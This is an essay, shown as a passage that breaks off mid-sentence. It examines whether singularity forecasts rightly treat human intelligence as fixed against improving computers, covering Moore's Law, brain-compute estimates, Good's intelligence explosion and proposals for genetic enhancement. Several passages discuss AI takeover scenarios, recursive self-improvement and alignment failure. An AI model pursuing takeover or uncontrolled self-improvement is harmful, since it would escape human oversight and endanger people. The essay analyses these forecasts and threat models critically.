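# Fast-improving computers and fixed human intelligence: the assumption and the biotechnology challenge to it

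## What the assumption says and how its two sides are measured

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes further change too fast or too strange to foresee. Many forecasts of a singularity are based on comparing computers, which have improved rapidly for more than half a century, with the human mind, which forecasters treat as constant. On a graph, computers are a rising curve and the human mind is a flat line, and the singularity comes some time after the curve crosses the line.

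The comparison combines the claim that computing keeps doubling at a steady, short interval with the claim that human intelligence does not change. Either could be true while the other is false, and the evidence for each comes from a different field.

If machine and human ability could be measured on the same scale, we could calculate when machines would catch up with people. Suppose machines are at level M today, people are at level H, and machine ability doubles every d years. Machines then reach the human level after d × log₂(H/M) years. Raising H delays this only modestly. With a doubling time of 18 months, making people twice as able would delay it by 18 months, and making them ten times as able would delay it by about five years. This is why a forecaster can draw human ability as a flat line without much worry. But the calculation needs a doubling time for machine ability itself and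 a unit in which human ability can double, and both are harder to establish than they look on the graph.

### Moore's Law and its wordings

The usual evidence for steady doubling is Moore's Law, named after Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. It began as an argument about the cost of chips, or integrated circuits, which are pieces of silicon that carry many electronic components, chiefly the transistors that do the computing. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) observed that adding components to a chip spreads a nearly fixed cost over more parts, until defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore projected that it would reach 65,000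 by 1975.

Moore based the forecast on very few data points. In *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006), he recalled that the latest was a device with about sixty components that Fairchild had not yet put on sale, and that he never expected the forecast to be very precise.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed a factor of about 20 in this growth to larger chips and a factor of about 32 to finer lines, which together explain a 640-fold increase. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to clever design, which had removed space once taken up by isolation and wiring. Little of that space was left to remove, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. It slowed immediately, because the memory chips he had counted on to sustain the faster pace lost data when stray radiation hit them.

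Moore had also changed what he was counting. Ilkka Tuomi pointed out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the 1965 forecast concerned the chip with the cheapest components, while the 1975 one concerned the most complex chip anyone could make. Ethan Mollick (2006) concluded that Moore's Law is several laws that replaced one another as the industry changed, and that these revisions made it look like a single accurate prediction.

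Neither forecast contains the 18-month figure that popular accounts usually give. "I never said 18 months," Moore told his interviewer in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997). He told Engineer Live (2005) that the figure probably came from Dave House, a colleague at Intel, and that it described computing power. The reasoning, as Tuomi reports it, combined the two-year doubling of transistors with the rise in clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes each second. If a chip has more transistors and also runs faster, its performance should double sooner than its transistor count does. Writers then misapplied the 18 months to the transistor count. In April 2002 Intel's website attributed the 18-month figure to Moore's original paper.

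In an undated interview, Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, Moore said that the number of transistors on a chip did double every 18 months for a while. That rate does not hold over longer periods. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. Tuomi calculated that doubling every 18 months would have given the Pentium 4 about 1.4 billion more transistors than it had. Doubling every two years would have given it only about 10 million more.

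A few months' difference in doubling time matters a great deal in a forecast that spans decades:

| Doubling time | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months (Moore, 1965) | about 1,000-fold | about 1 billion-fold |
| 18 months (popular version) | about 100-fold | about 1 million-fold |
| 24 months (Moore, 1975) | 32-fold | about 33,000-fold |

In what follows, Moore's Law means the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

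### Four measures of progress in computing

Writers on the singularity often move from Moore's Law to "computers" and then to "machine intelligence" as though they all grew together, but at least four quantities are involved.

Transistor count is the number of transistors on a chip. Performance can change while the count stays the same. Mollick cites Intel's 486 processor, which went from 20 million instructions per second in 1989 to 41 million in 1991 with no change in the number of transistors. The reverse also happens. In 1998 Intel sold one version of its Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors and, a couple of months later, another with 19 million. Tuomi explains that the extra transistors were memory that Intel had moved onto the chip.

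Price-performance is the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. According to Moore, finished chips had cost roughly a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business, so price-performance improved as engineers packed more transistors into the same area and each one became cheaper. By the mid-2000s a dollar bought about ten million transistors. Cheap transistors do not guarantee cheap computation, though, because a system's speed also depends on its memory, design and software.

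Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, that is, to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. It is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each performs per second, multiplied by the running time. A company can therefore raise it by buying more chips, even if the chips themselves are no better than last year's. Training compute can outrun Moore's Law for as long as budgets keep growing. (How fast each of these quantities now grows is a matter for a later section.)

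The ability of AI systems, by contrast, has no natural unit. Chess comes closest to having one with its Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64 percent. In a January 2018 blog post, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) showed that the ratings of chess programs had climbed in nearly a straight line for over thirty years while the underlying hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. CITP took this as a sign of steeply diminishing returns, but that interpretation depends on the choice of scale. Each 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so a straight line in ratings is an exponential in odds. The safer conclusion is that each doubling of computation added a roughly constant number of rating points, and that nobody could have derived that number from Moore's Law.

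Moore did not infer machine intelligence from his law either. When Engineer Live asked him in 2005 whether processing power would approach that of the human brain, he said that computers were going in the wrong direction and needed a completely different approach, starting from how the brain works. He did think steady work might achieve individual abilities, such as recognising language. Machines have since gone far beyond recognising language, using neural networks, a method loosely inspired by the brain, and enormous amounts of training compute.

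### The intelligence explosion

The idea that machines would quickly surpass people after reaching the human level is as old as Moore's Law and does not depend on it. The British mathematician Irving John Good proposed it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which he wrote in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

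Good's argument includes no doubling time. Moore's Law can at most help estimate when the first such machine arrives, and after that the pace of improvement depends on the machines themselves. Good's threshold is the ability of the cleverest person, so it rises if people become cleverer.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the pace of growth depends on how much each gain in intelligence helps with the next. If machines improve at a rate proportional to their intelligence, their intelligence grows exponentially. CITP considered the case where the rate is proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence then grows roughly as T log T over a time T, barely faster than linearly. CITP thought such diminishing returns were very plausible for machine design, but granted that nobody can know for sure.

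### What an IQ score measures

IQ is the usual measure of human intelligence. A person answers a set of problems, and the tester compares the result with those of a large sample of people the same age, using a scale on which the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. Scores follow a bell curve, so about two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115.

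An IQ score therefore shows where a person ranks in the population. A score of 140 is 2.67 SDs above the average, and about one person in 260 scores that high. A score of 70 is two SDs below it, and about one person in 44 scores that low. It is meaningless to call the person with 140 twice as intelligent as the person with 70, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the test's publisher had set the average at 500 and the SD at 100, as some examination boards do, the same answers would score 767 and 300, a ratio of 2.6. Only the order of the two people and the distance between them in SDs would stay the same.

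A treatment could meaningfully be said to raise a person's IQ by 15 points, which would move someone of average IQ above about five people in six. But doubling an IQ has no meaning, so IQ cannot be used as H in the formula for when machines match humans. The scale is also unreliable near the top, because only about one person in 30,000 should reach 160, and test publishers struggle to find enough such people to calibrate a test.

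People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do better than average on quite different kinds, such as completing patterns of shapes. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a common factor accounts for these correlations. Psychologists now call it general cognitive ability, or g, and treat an IQ score as an estimate of where a person stands on it. Researchers infer g from differences between people, so it barely reflects abilities that everybody shares, such as recognising a face or crossing a cluttered room. A machine may well lack those abilities, so a high IQ score does not have the same implications for a computer program's other abilities as it does for a person's.

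### Three senses of "fixed"

"Human intelligence is fixed" can mean that the brain's inherited biology stays the same, that people's test performance stays the same, or that what people can achieve with their tools stays the same.

In the strictest sense, fixed human intelligence means fixed inherited biology, which is what genetic technology would alter. Natural selection can alter it too, but over many generations, which is very slow compared with a doubling time of two years.

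Test performance can shift while the genes stay put, for instance through better schooling or nutrition. IQ scores hide such shifts by construction, because publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they test a new sample. A population could answer more questions correctly every decade and still have an average IQ of 100. To find out whether performance has moved, researchers must score new test-takers against an old sample. (The results of doing so come later.)

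Achievement with tools is the loosest sense of human intelligence, and in this sense it has plainly not been fixed. The chip industry is an example. Moore wondered in 1965 whether automated procedures might one day turn a logic diagram into a working circuit without special engineering, and Mollick counts computer-aided design among the causes of the growth that followed. Engineers' brains were much the same as before, but they could now design circuits that nobody could have drawn by hand. The work also came to need more people. Moore said in 1997 that what his industry once did "relatively casually" now took teams of PhDs, and that Intel alone would spend about $2.5 billion on research that year. The rising curve in the singularity graph therefore partly reflects what people could do with better tools and more help.

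The disagreement is mainly about whether inherited human biology will change. Many forecasters of a singularity hold that it won't, and that machines will therefore surpass human intelligence and keep improving. The physicists Stephen Hawking and Stephen Hsu have answered that genetic technology could raise human intelligence too, which would raise the level machines have to exceed. Others would instead connect brains directly to computers, so that people benefit from the machines' progress rather than compete with it.

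## The case that machines will pass an unchanging human mind

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, set out the standard picture in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence, and with it the singularity, within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His main evidence was that progress in computer hardware had followed an "amazingly steady curve."

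Predicting a date from a hardware trend requires knowing how much hardware a mind needs, and in the early 1990s nobody agreed on that. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's raw power. Most participants accepted an estimate that parity was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range for the singularity. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people usually suppose. If so, the computers of the day might have been ten billion times too weak, and Vinge conceded that the singularity might then never come.

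His thirty years ran out in 2023 without a machine that clearly met his description. His outer limit of 2030 is still ahead.

### Measuring a brain in operations per second

The estimate of ten to forty years came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who worked it out more fully in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). IQ cannot be used to compare people with computers, so Moravec asked how fast a computer would have to run to do a brain's work. He began with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs do a similar job.

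The retina detects edges and movements at a million points in an image, about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it does as much computing for its size, matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. That is only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec thought too few to simulate one, so his figure assumes efficient programs that imitate whole groups of neurons.

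Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, which would have taken a general-purpose computer about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the match as support for his estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction. A thirtieth is the number that makes the two estimates agree, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, a third would have seemed as plausible.

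Moravec also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power, from 10¹² operations a second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). The last increase came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of by neuron count. By his first estimate, the supercomputers of 1998 had already overtaken the brain.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts are the best known, used higher figures. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to one of his books, he estimated that reproducing what each region of the brain does would take 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and simulating every neuron about 10¹⁹. He got the second figure by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections per neuron, 10² signals a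 second per connection and 10³ calculations per signal.

### From an estimate to a date

With both sides in operations per second, the catch-up formula given earlier, d × log₂(H/M), can produce a date.

According to Moravec, an individual AI program had about 500 MIPS to run on in 1998. That is 200,000 times short of his figure for the brain, or 17.6 doublings. He reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. Starting from 500 MIPS in 1998, and treating an instruction and a calculation as the same thing, the formula gives these years for parity:

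| Doubling time | Brain at 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | Brain at 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, by region) | Brain at 10¹⁹ (Kurzweil, by neuron) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 2016 | 2022 | 2032 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2034 | 2049 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2046 | 2066 |

The highest estimate of the brain's computing power is 100,000 times the lowest, but with yearly doubling this difference moves the date when computers match the brain by only about 17 years. This is why forecasters could worry so little about not knowing what a brain does. Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. Changing the doubling time from one year to two would move his date by about as much.

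Kurzweil argued that the doubling time for computer speed was shrinking. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* he reported that speed per unit cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. His appendix assumes that computing power is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so W grows exponentially. If the resources that people devote to computing also grow exponentially, then dW/dt = k·e^(ct)·W, and W becomes an exponential whose exponent is itself exponential.

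On this basis, Kurzweil's appendix forecasts that $1,000 will buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023, and that one cent will buy it around 2037. By about 2049, $1,000 would buy the computing power of all human brains together. Computing power per dollar would thus grow 100,000-fold between 2023 and 2037, doubling about every ten months, and another 100,000-fold by 2049, doubling about every nine. Kurzweil keeps the human side of the comparison fixed at ten billion brains, each performing 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

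The derivation's weak point is its claim that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, as if computers did the discovering. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned a similar idea in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers, chips would double every 19 months instead of every 18. He admitted having no inside knowledge, and one reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on a machine from 1998. But if Yudkowsky was even roughly right, faster computers did little to help engineers develop still faster ones.

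Supercomputers arrived roughly on time. Moravec expected those of 2008 to exceed his figure for the brain, and that year IBM's Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ operations a second. Kurzweil expected 10¹⁶ by 2010, and Japan's K computer reached it in 2011. Cheaper machines have come closer to Moravec's forecast than to Kurzweil's. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, performs about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary arithmetic operations a second. That is close to Moravec's target, years before his date for it, but per dollar it is nearly 200 times short of what Kurzweil expected for 2023. The card is faster at the coarser arithmetic that AI programs can use, but not by enough to close that gap.

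*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) models AI ability as growing as e^(kt) and the natural brain's ability as constant, at a level that "can not be extended". The two are equal at time t₁. This is the formula above with a doubling time of ln 2/k, but Kitamura gives no value for k and no unit of ability, so the model can't be used to calculate a date for t₁.

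Kitamura focuses on what people do after t₁. In the paper's scenario, they first attach machines to their brains. This works only up to a point, because Kitamura requires a person's own brain to do the thinking behind any genuine consent, and that brain has a fixed capacity. They then add brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, which Kitamura assumes engineers could enlarge without limit. That assumption guarantees that people can keep up. Kitamura mentions genetic modification but does not model it, and acknowledges that the paper leaves out how fast any of these technologies would improve.

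### From computing power to intelligence

Nearly all the dates given so far are for hardware. A computer that matches the brain in operations per second could still do nothing intelligent if nobody knew how to program it, so these forecasts also have to assume that computing power will lead to intelligence. Moravec stated this assumption openly in a chapter of his 1998 book, writing that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power".

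He had evidence for this from his own field. A vision program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, complex grey patches with 10, and a road with 100. He also had an explanation for AI's long disappointment. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had little money and spread it across more and more small machines, so their programs still had about 1 MIPS to run on. When the available power began doubling yearly after 1990, programs started to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

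Moravec recalled that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held the rival view that existing computers were already powerful enough and the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy jokingly put the number needed at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The AI systems of the 2020s needed enormous amounts of training compute, which supports Moravec's view. But in his account of computer chess, Moravec credits "a handful of good ideas" as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences examined. On this evidence, computing power looks necessary but may not be sufficient.

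All three forecasters expected intelligence to arrive later than the hardware. Vinge expected many false starts in writing the software, so he thought machines would need substantially more power than the brain before they became intelligent. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that machines would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, about two decades after his date for the hardware.

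In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge must tell a machine from a person by conversation, by the end of the 2020s. He expected personal computers to have the necessary hardware by about 2020 and programmers to have good models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He granted in Edge's piece that the software was the more controversial part. He was optimistic because the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, which he thought would soon let researchers understand every region of the brain and copy how it works. The language models that have come closest to his goal learned from huge quantities of text and owe little to brain scans, so if his date turns out to be right, it will be partly by luck.

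The formula does not cover this delay. Moravec's estimate of twenty years and Kurzweil's of ten are judgements about how hard the programming is, and knowing the doubling time will not show whether either is right.

### Why forecasters drew the human line flat

The argument for treating the human mind as constant rests mostly on comparing brains with computers as pieces of engineering. Kurzweil pointed out that signals in the brain travel at about 100 metres a second, while signals in a machine can travel at close to the speed of light, about three million times faster. The skull has room for only about a hundred trillion connections. A larger cerebral cortex helped to make humans cleverer than other primates, but it evolved very slowly.

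People also cannot copy what they know. A child has to learn to read from the beginning, no matter how many people can already read. Moravec observed that a speech-recognition program may take years to train, but every customer's copy is then "born" fully educated. He expected large computers to do the training and small ones to run the results, which is roughly how AI companies work now. Kurzweil added that machines able to do engineering could redesign themselves by reading and changing their own source code.

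The slowness of neurons is the weakest of these reasons, because the forecasters have already allowed for it. An estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations a second for the whole brain reflects both the slowness of each neuron and the enormous number working in parallel, so treating the slowness as a separate handicap would count it twice.

The other reasons explain why a computer that keeps doubling in power would overtake a brain, but they do not show that human intelligence must stay fixed. People already differ widely in measured intelligence, although they all have slow neurons and skulls of roughly the same size. Kurzweil himself wrote that people were beginning to rewrite their own biology through biotechnology, but in a "much slower and far more limited way" than machines would. His claim is about relative speed, so it leaves room for people to improve.

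Constant human minds also matter to these forecasts because people design the computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined chip engineers whose minds ran as software on the chips they made. If 18 months of thinking doubles the speed of the chips, the first doubling takes 18 months, the second nine and the third four and a half. The infinite series of doublings would take three years in total unless physical limits stopped it. Yudkowsky was sure they would, and he did not think the scenario realistic. But it suggests that Moore's Law remained an ordinary exponential partly because human engineers think no faster than they used to. If people became cleverer, machines would have a higher level to reach, but cleverer engineers would be building them.

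### Who holds the assumption

Vinge did not assume that human intelligence would stay fixed. He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: an intelligent computer, large computer networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Only the first three depended on better hardware. He thought it "very likely" that amplifying human intelligence would be a much easier way to reach it than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He wrote that a scientist with a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He said little about genetics, though, and most of the projects he proposed were for better software, networks and interfaces.

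Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by doing so "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by 2045. In his forecasts, progress leaves behind the people who decline to merge. Computerwoche's summary of his dates likewise specifies that technical progress in 2045 will be too fast for "unenhanced human intelligence" to follow. When Stephen Hawking proposed improving people genetically, Kurzweil replied in 2001 that biology was too slow.

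Moravec comes closest to assuming that human intelligence is fixed. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that never rises, and computing power as a flood that covers arithmetic first, then chess, and finally social interaction and hand-eye coordination. But even he advised people to build arks before the water reached the peaks.

The plainest statement of the assumption is probably in the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, where a reader, Tim Tyler, took it as agreed that the genetics of the human brain were "for all intents and purposes in a state of stasis". Tyler then argued that culture and machines were steadily adding to human intelligence.

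These writers hold the unaided, unmodified brain constant, and most of them expect people to gain in some other way. Their disagreement with Hawking and Hsu is narrower than the flat line suggests. They disagree about whether genetic improvement could be large enough and soon enough to matter. A forecaster who thinks it could not may reasonably leave it off the graph, but that judgment is a prediction about biotechnology and needs its own evidence.

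### Which arguments survive without it

Moravec's kind of argument depends heavily on computing power doubling steadily. Slower doubling would delay the date when machines match the human mind, and if doubling stopped before then, the argument would give no date. Kurzweil tried to protect his forecast from the end of Moore's Law by treating the law as one case of a longer trend. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computing had already grown exponentially through four earlier technologies before the integrated circuit, and that another would take over when chips reached their limit. He also claimed that a dollar bought a billion times as much computation as when he was a student, and that the next billionfold gain would take only 25 years, which would require a doubling every ten months.

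Good's intelligence explosion does not depend on rapid improvement in computer hardware or on human intelligence staying fixed. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon said in 2012 that their case for an intelligence explosion does not assume that Moore's Law continues. Yudkowsky went further and called Moore's Law "a red herring" for predicting when AI will arrive. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he wrote that the central question is how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He treated Moore's Law as one of many pieces of evidence on that question, along with human evolution and the history of chess programs.

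Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this reasoning to present-day AI companies. It argues that if AI systems took over all AI research, better software could produce still better software, and this feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. The argument does not require a forecast of when a chip will match a brain, but it does require returns to stay high enough, which a fast growth rate today does not establish. Princeton CITP pointed out that exponential growth need not be explosive, since a savings account that pays one percent also grows exponentially.

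Smarter people would raise the level that Good's machine has to reach, but once a machine reached it, the feedback could still start. They would weaken Vinge's argument less, because he counted biological improvement among the ways to create greater-than-human intelligence. If genetic technology succeeded on a large enough scale, the people it produced could begin his singularity.

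## The case that biotechnology will raise human intelligence too

### Hawking's two remedies

In September 2001 the German magazine Focus asked Stephen Hawking what was more likely to follow mankind, robots with superior artificial intelligence or a genetically engineered human "super race". Hawking replied that genetic engineering would let people increase the complexity of their DNA and improve the human race. But progress would be slow, because "one will have to wait about 18 years" to see the effect of a genetic change, while computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw a real danger that computers would develop intelligence and take over. To counter it, he called for urgent work on direct connections between brains and computers, so that computers would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it.

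Newspapers reported almost the reverse. Carrell (2001) wrote in the Independent article *Hawking: it's time for GM people* that Hawking wanted genetic engineering to stop computers overtaking human intelligence, and mentioned brain connections only as an alternative. Carrell also quoted Hawking as saying that "we should follow this road" if biological systems were to remain superior to electronic ones. KurzweilAI.net, which had run a similar story, then asked Hawking for his original words. Angelica (2001) published what he sent in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, and it does not include the line about following this road. Angelica suspected that something had been lost in translation from English to German and back.

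Ray Kurzweil called genetic engineering through the birth cycle "absurdly slow" because he expected machines to surpass people before the first engineered generation grew up. He was responding to the newspaper version of Hawking's views. When he saw what Hawking had actually written, he said it was closer to his own thinking. They agreed that connecting brains to computers was more urgent.

Hawking gave the same answer a month later to Highfield (2001), in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*. Highfield suggested that Hawking disapproved of genetically modified humans but thought them inevitable, and Hawking did not dispute either point. In 2014 he repeated the comparison in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, now attributing the 18 months to Moore's Law. He added that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", could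 not compete with computers and would be superseded. Hawking thought genetics alone would probably be too slow to keep humans ahead, although people often cite him for the idea that it will.

Hawking compares a delay with a doubling time. In 18 years, computers that double in performance every 18 months improve about 4,000-fold, and those that double every two years improve about 500-fold. But the 18 years are only the wait for the first engineered people to grow up. If the technology improved every year, each year's babies would be more intelligent than the previous year's, and 18 years later the same would be true of each year's new adults. The delay postpones the rise in human intelligence but doesn't determine how fast it would be. Hawking didn't estimate that rate, so his comparison doesn't establish how far behind computers people would end up.

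### Hsu's argument that people and machines will improve together

Stephen Hsu, a physicist then at Michigan State University, made a more optimistic argument in *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them* (Nautilus, 2015). Hsu had a stake in the field. He had founded a cognitive genomics laboratory at the Chinese sequencing company BGI, and he also co-founded Genomic Prediction, which tests IVF embryos, as Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports.

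Hsu began by arguing that AI is harder than it looks. He described it as a search through all possible programs for the tiny subset that would behave intelligently. Evolution did this search by brute force, using trillions of creatures over billions of years. Engineers were getting hardware that could simulate a brain, but Hsu thought they had little idea how to find the right program. Hans Moravec had expected intelligence to follow from computing power, but Hsu thought it would come only with new ideas.

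Hsu thought that very few people produce ideas of this kind. Alan Turing and John von Neumann contributed to the computer that stores its program in memory and can change it while running. Hsu considered this design a great leap for its time, though it seems obvious now. He also worried that some fields were reaching the limits of the human mind. He quoted the linguist Noam Chomsky, who said in 1983 that many of the brightest students at MIT were choosing biology over physics, perhaps because biology still had discoveries within an intelligent person's range. The best AI researchers seemed to be struggling too. They could tune neural networks but not explain the results, and Hsu found it "hard to imagine systematic improvements without deeper comprehension."

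Hsu proposed that genomics could produce people able to understand advanced computers. By 2015, sequencing a human genome cost less than $1,000, and clinics could already examine an embryo's DNA. Hsu expected that CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at chosen places, would eventually be used in human reproduction. Thousands of genetic variants each have a small effect on cognitive ability, and he estimated very roughly that having the favourable version of every one would raise it by 100 standard deviations. Hawking had talked of making DNA more complex, which Hsu's proposal does not require.

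The last step was a feedback loop. Hsu used machine learning to predict traits from genomes, and he expected much better predictions once researchers had data from about a million people. Cleverer people would invent better machine-learning methods, which would improve the predictions and so help produce still cleverer people.

Hsu contrasted the result with the "standard science-fiction scenario", in which computers keep getting cleverer while people hardly change. He pictured ordinary people who no longer understand what is going on, enhanced people who drive change for the next hundred years, and many kinds of machine intelligence. He allowed that machines might eventually surpass the enhanced people too, but claimed that people would stay involved for much longer than the assumption of fixed human intelligence suggests.

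The part of the argument about comprehension now looks weak. AI systems have improved enormously since 2015, but their builders still do not understand how they work. Mother Jones' *Creating baby geniuses to thwart the AI threat?* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as admitting in April 2025 that this lack of understanding makes it hard to rule out dangerous behaviour. Training turned out to do much of Hsu's search automatically. Researchers needed good ideas and a great deal of computing power to set it up, but they did not need to understand the program it found. This largely removes Hsu's main reason for expecting that advances in AI would have to come after advances in human intelligence.

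The two halves of Hsu's loop also run at very different speeds. Machine learning can improve genetic prediction straight away, but a child who benefits from it cannot improve machine learning for about twenty years. He wrote that embryo engineering would probably have begun by 2050, and that the people designing machines in that year would be smarter. Both can be true only if the engineering starts by about 2030.

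Hsu also suggested that once machines reach human intelligence, ethics will slow their improvement by limiting how freely engineers can tinker with them, because restarting a being that has memories is not like restarting an operating system. But ethics already limits experiments on human embryos much more strictly, so this argument hardly favours biology.

### Smarter people to make AI safe

Some people who work on AI risk want cleverer humans because they hope such people could solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked on the problem for seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Mother Jones, he concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve it. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to argue for editing the genes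 of human embryos. About 100 people came to a meeting it held in June 2025. Undark reports that Hsu told them future historians would remember the meeting as the moment "when humans seized control of their own evolution".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are at Benson-Tilsen's former institute, give the fullest version of the strategy in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AI researchers to alchemists, who could not tell a real recipe for gold from an imaginary one. They think alignment can be solved, but that today's researchers are not clever enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works. Researchers in most fields can learn from failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a failure with superintelligent AI would kill everyone, so the first attempt has to succeed.

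They reject getting AI to solve the problem, because an AI clever enough to do so would already be dangerous and nobody would know how to check its answer. They would rather ask people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or von Neumann. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and they hope that even cleverer people could also learn to notice when they are fooling themselves.

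Yudkowsky and Soares give that second hope too little support. Intelligence and freedom from self-deception are different qualities, and the scientists they describe as clinging to pet theories are not stupid. A very clever person may be better both at finding mistakes and at inventing reasons to ignore them.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect enhanced people to keep up with AI. The researchers would need years or decades, so governments would first have to shut down the companies racing to build superintelligence. The two lines on the singularity graph would then swap, with law holding machine intelligence flat while biology raised human intelligence. They are not sure the biology would work, and they want other approaches tried too. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that smarter people might reduce the danger without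 solving alignment, for example by designing better treaties. Faster progress in medicine and science would also weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI.

The strategy has attracted some money. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) opened a grant round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It expects to give out $2–4 million of the $20–40 million planned for all its rounds that year, and to announce its recommendations by the end of November. The fund says enhancing intelligence would offer people another way to "keep pace with AI". This view is closer to the newspaper version of Hawking's than to that of Yudkowsky and Soares, who think people can keep pace only if AI development stops.

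In *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026), Benson-Tilsen, one of the people recommending grants in this round, says he is mainly looking for ways to let people become geniuses and is less interested in small gains. He favours genetic methods because they copy what nature has already done. Researchers need to know which variants tend to go with high ability, but not how the brain produces it. He says the drawbacks are that only future children can benefit and that the methods are harder to refine by trial and error.

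### Would smarter people build dangerous AI sooner?

Clever people are already building AI, and more of them might build it faster. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025) gives his reasons for thinking that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would reduce the risk of AI killing everyone. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026) lists every reason he could think of why it might increase that risk. He does not believe everything on the second list, but says some of it gives him real pause. Both essays assume that AGI will kill everyone unless somebody solves alignment first, so their arguments matter less to a reader who thinks that outcome unlikely.

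Part 1 includes what Benson-Tilsen calls a three-line proof, though he admits it isn't really one:

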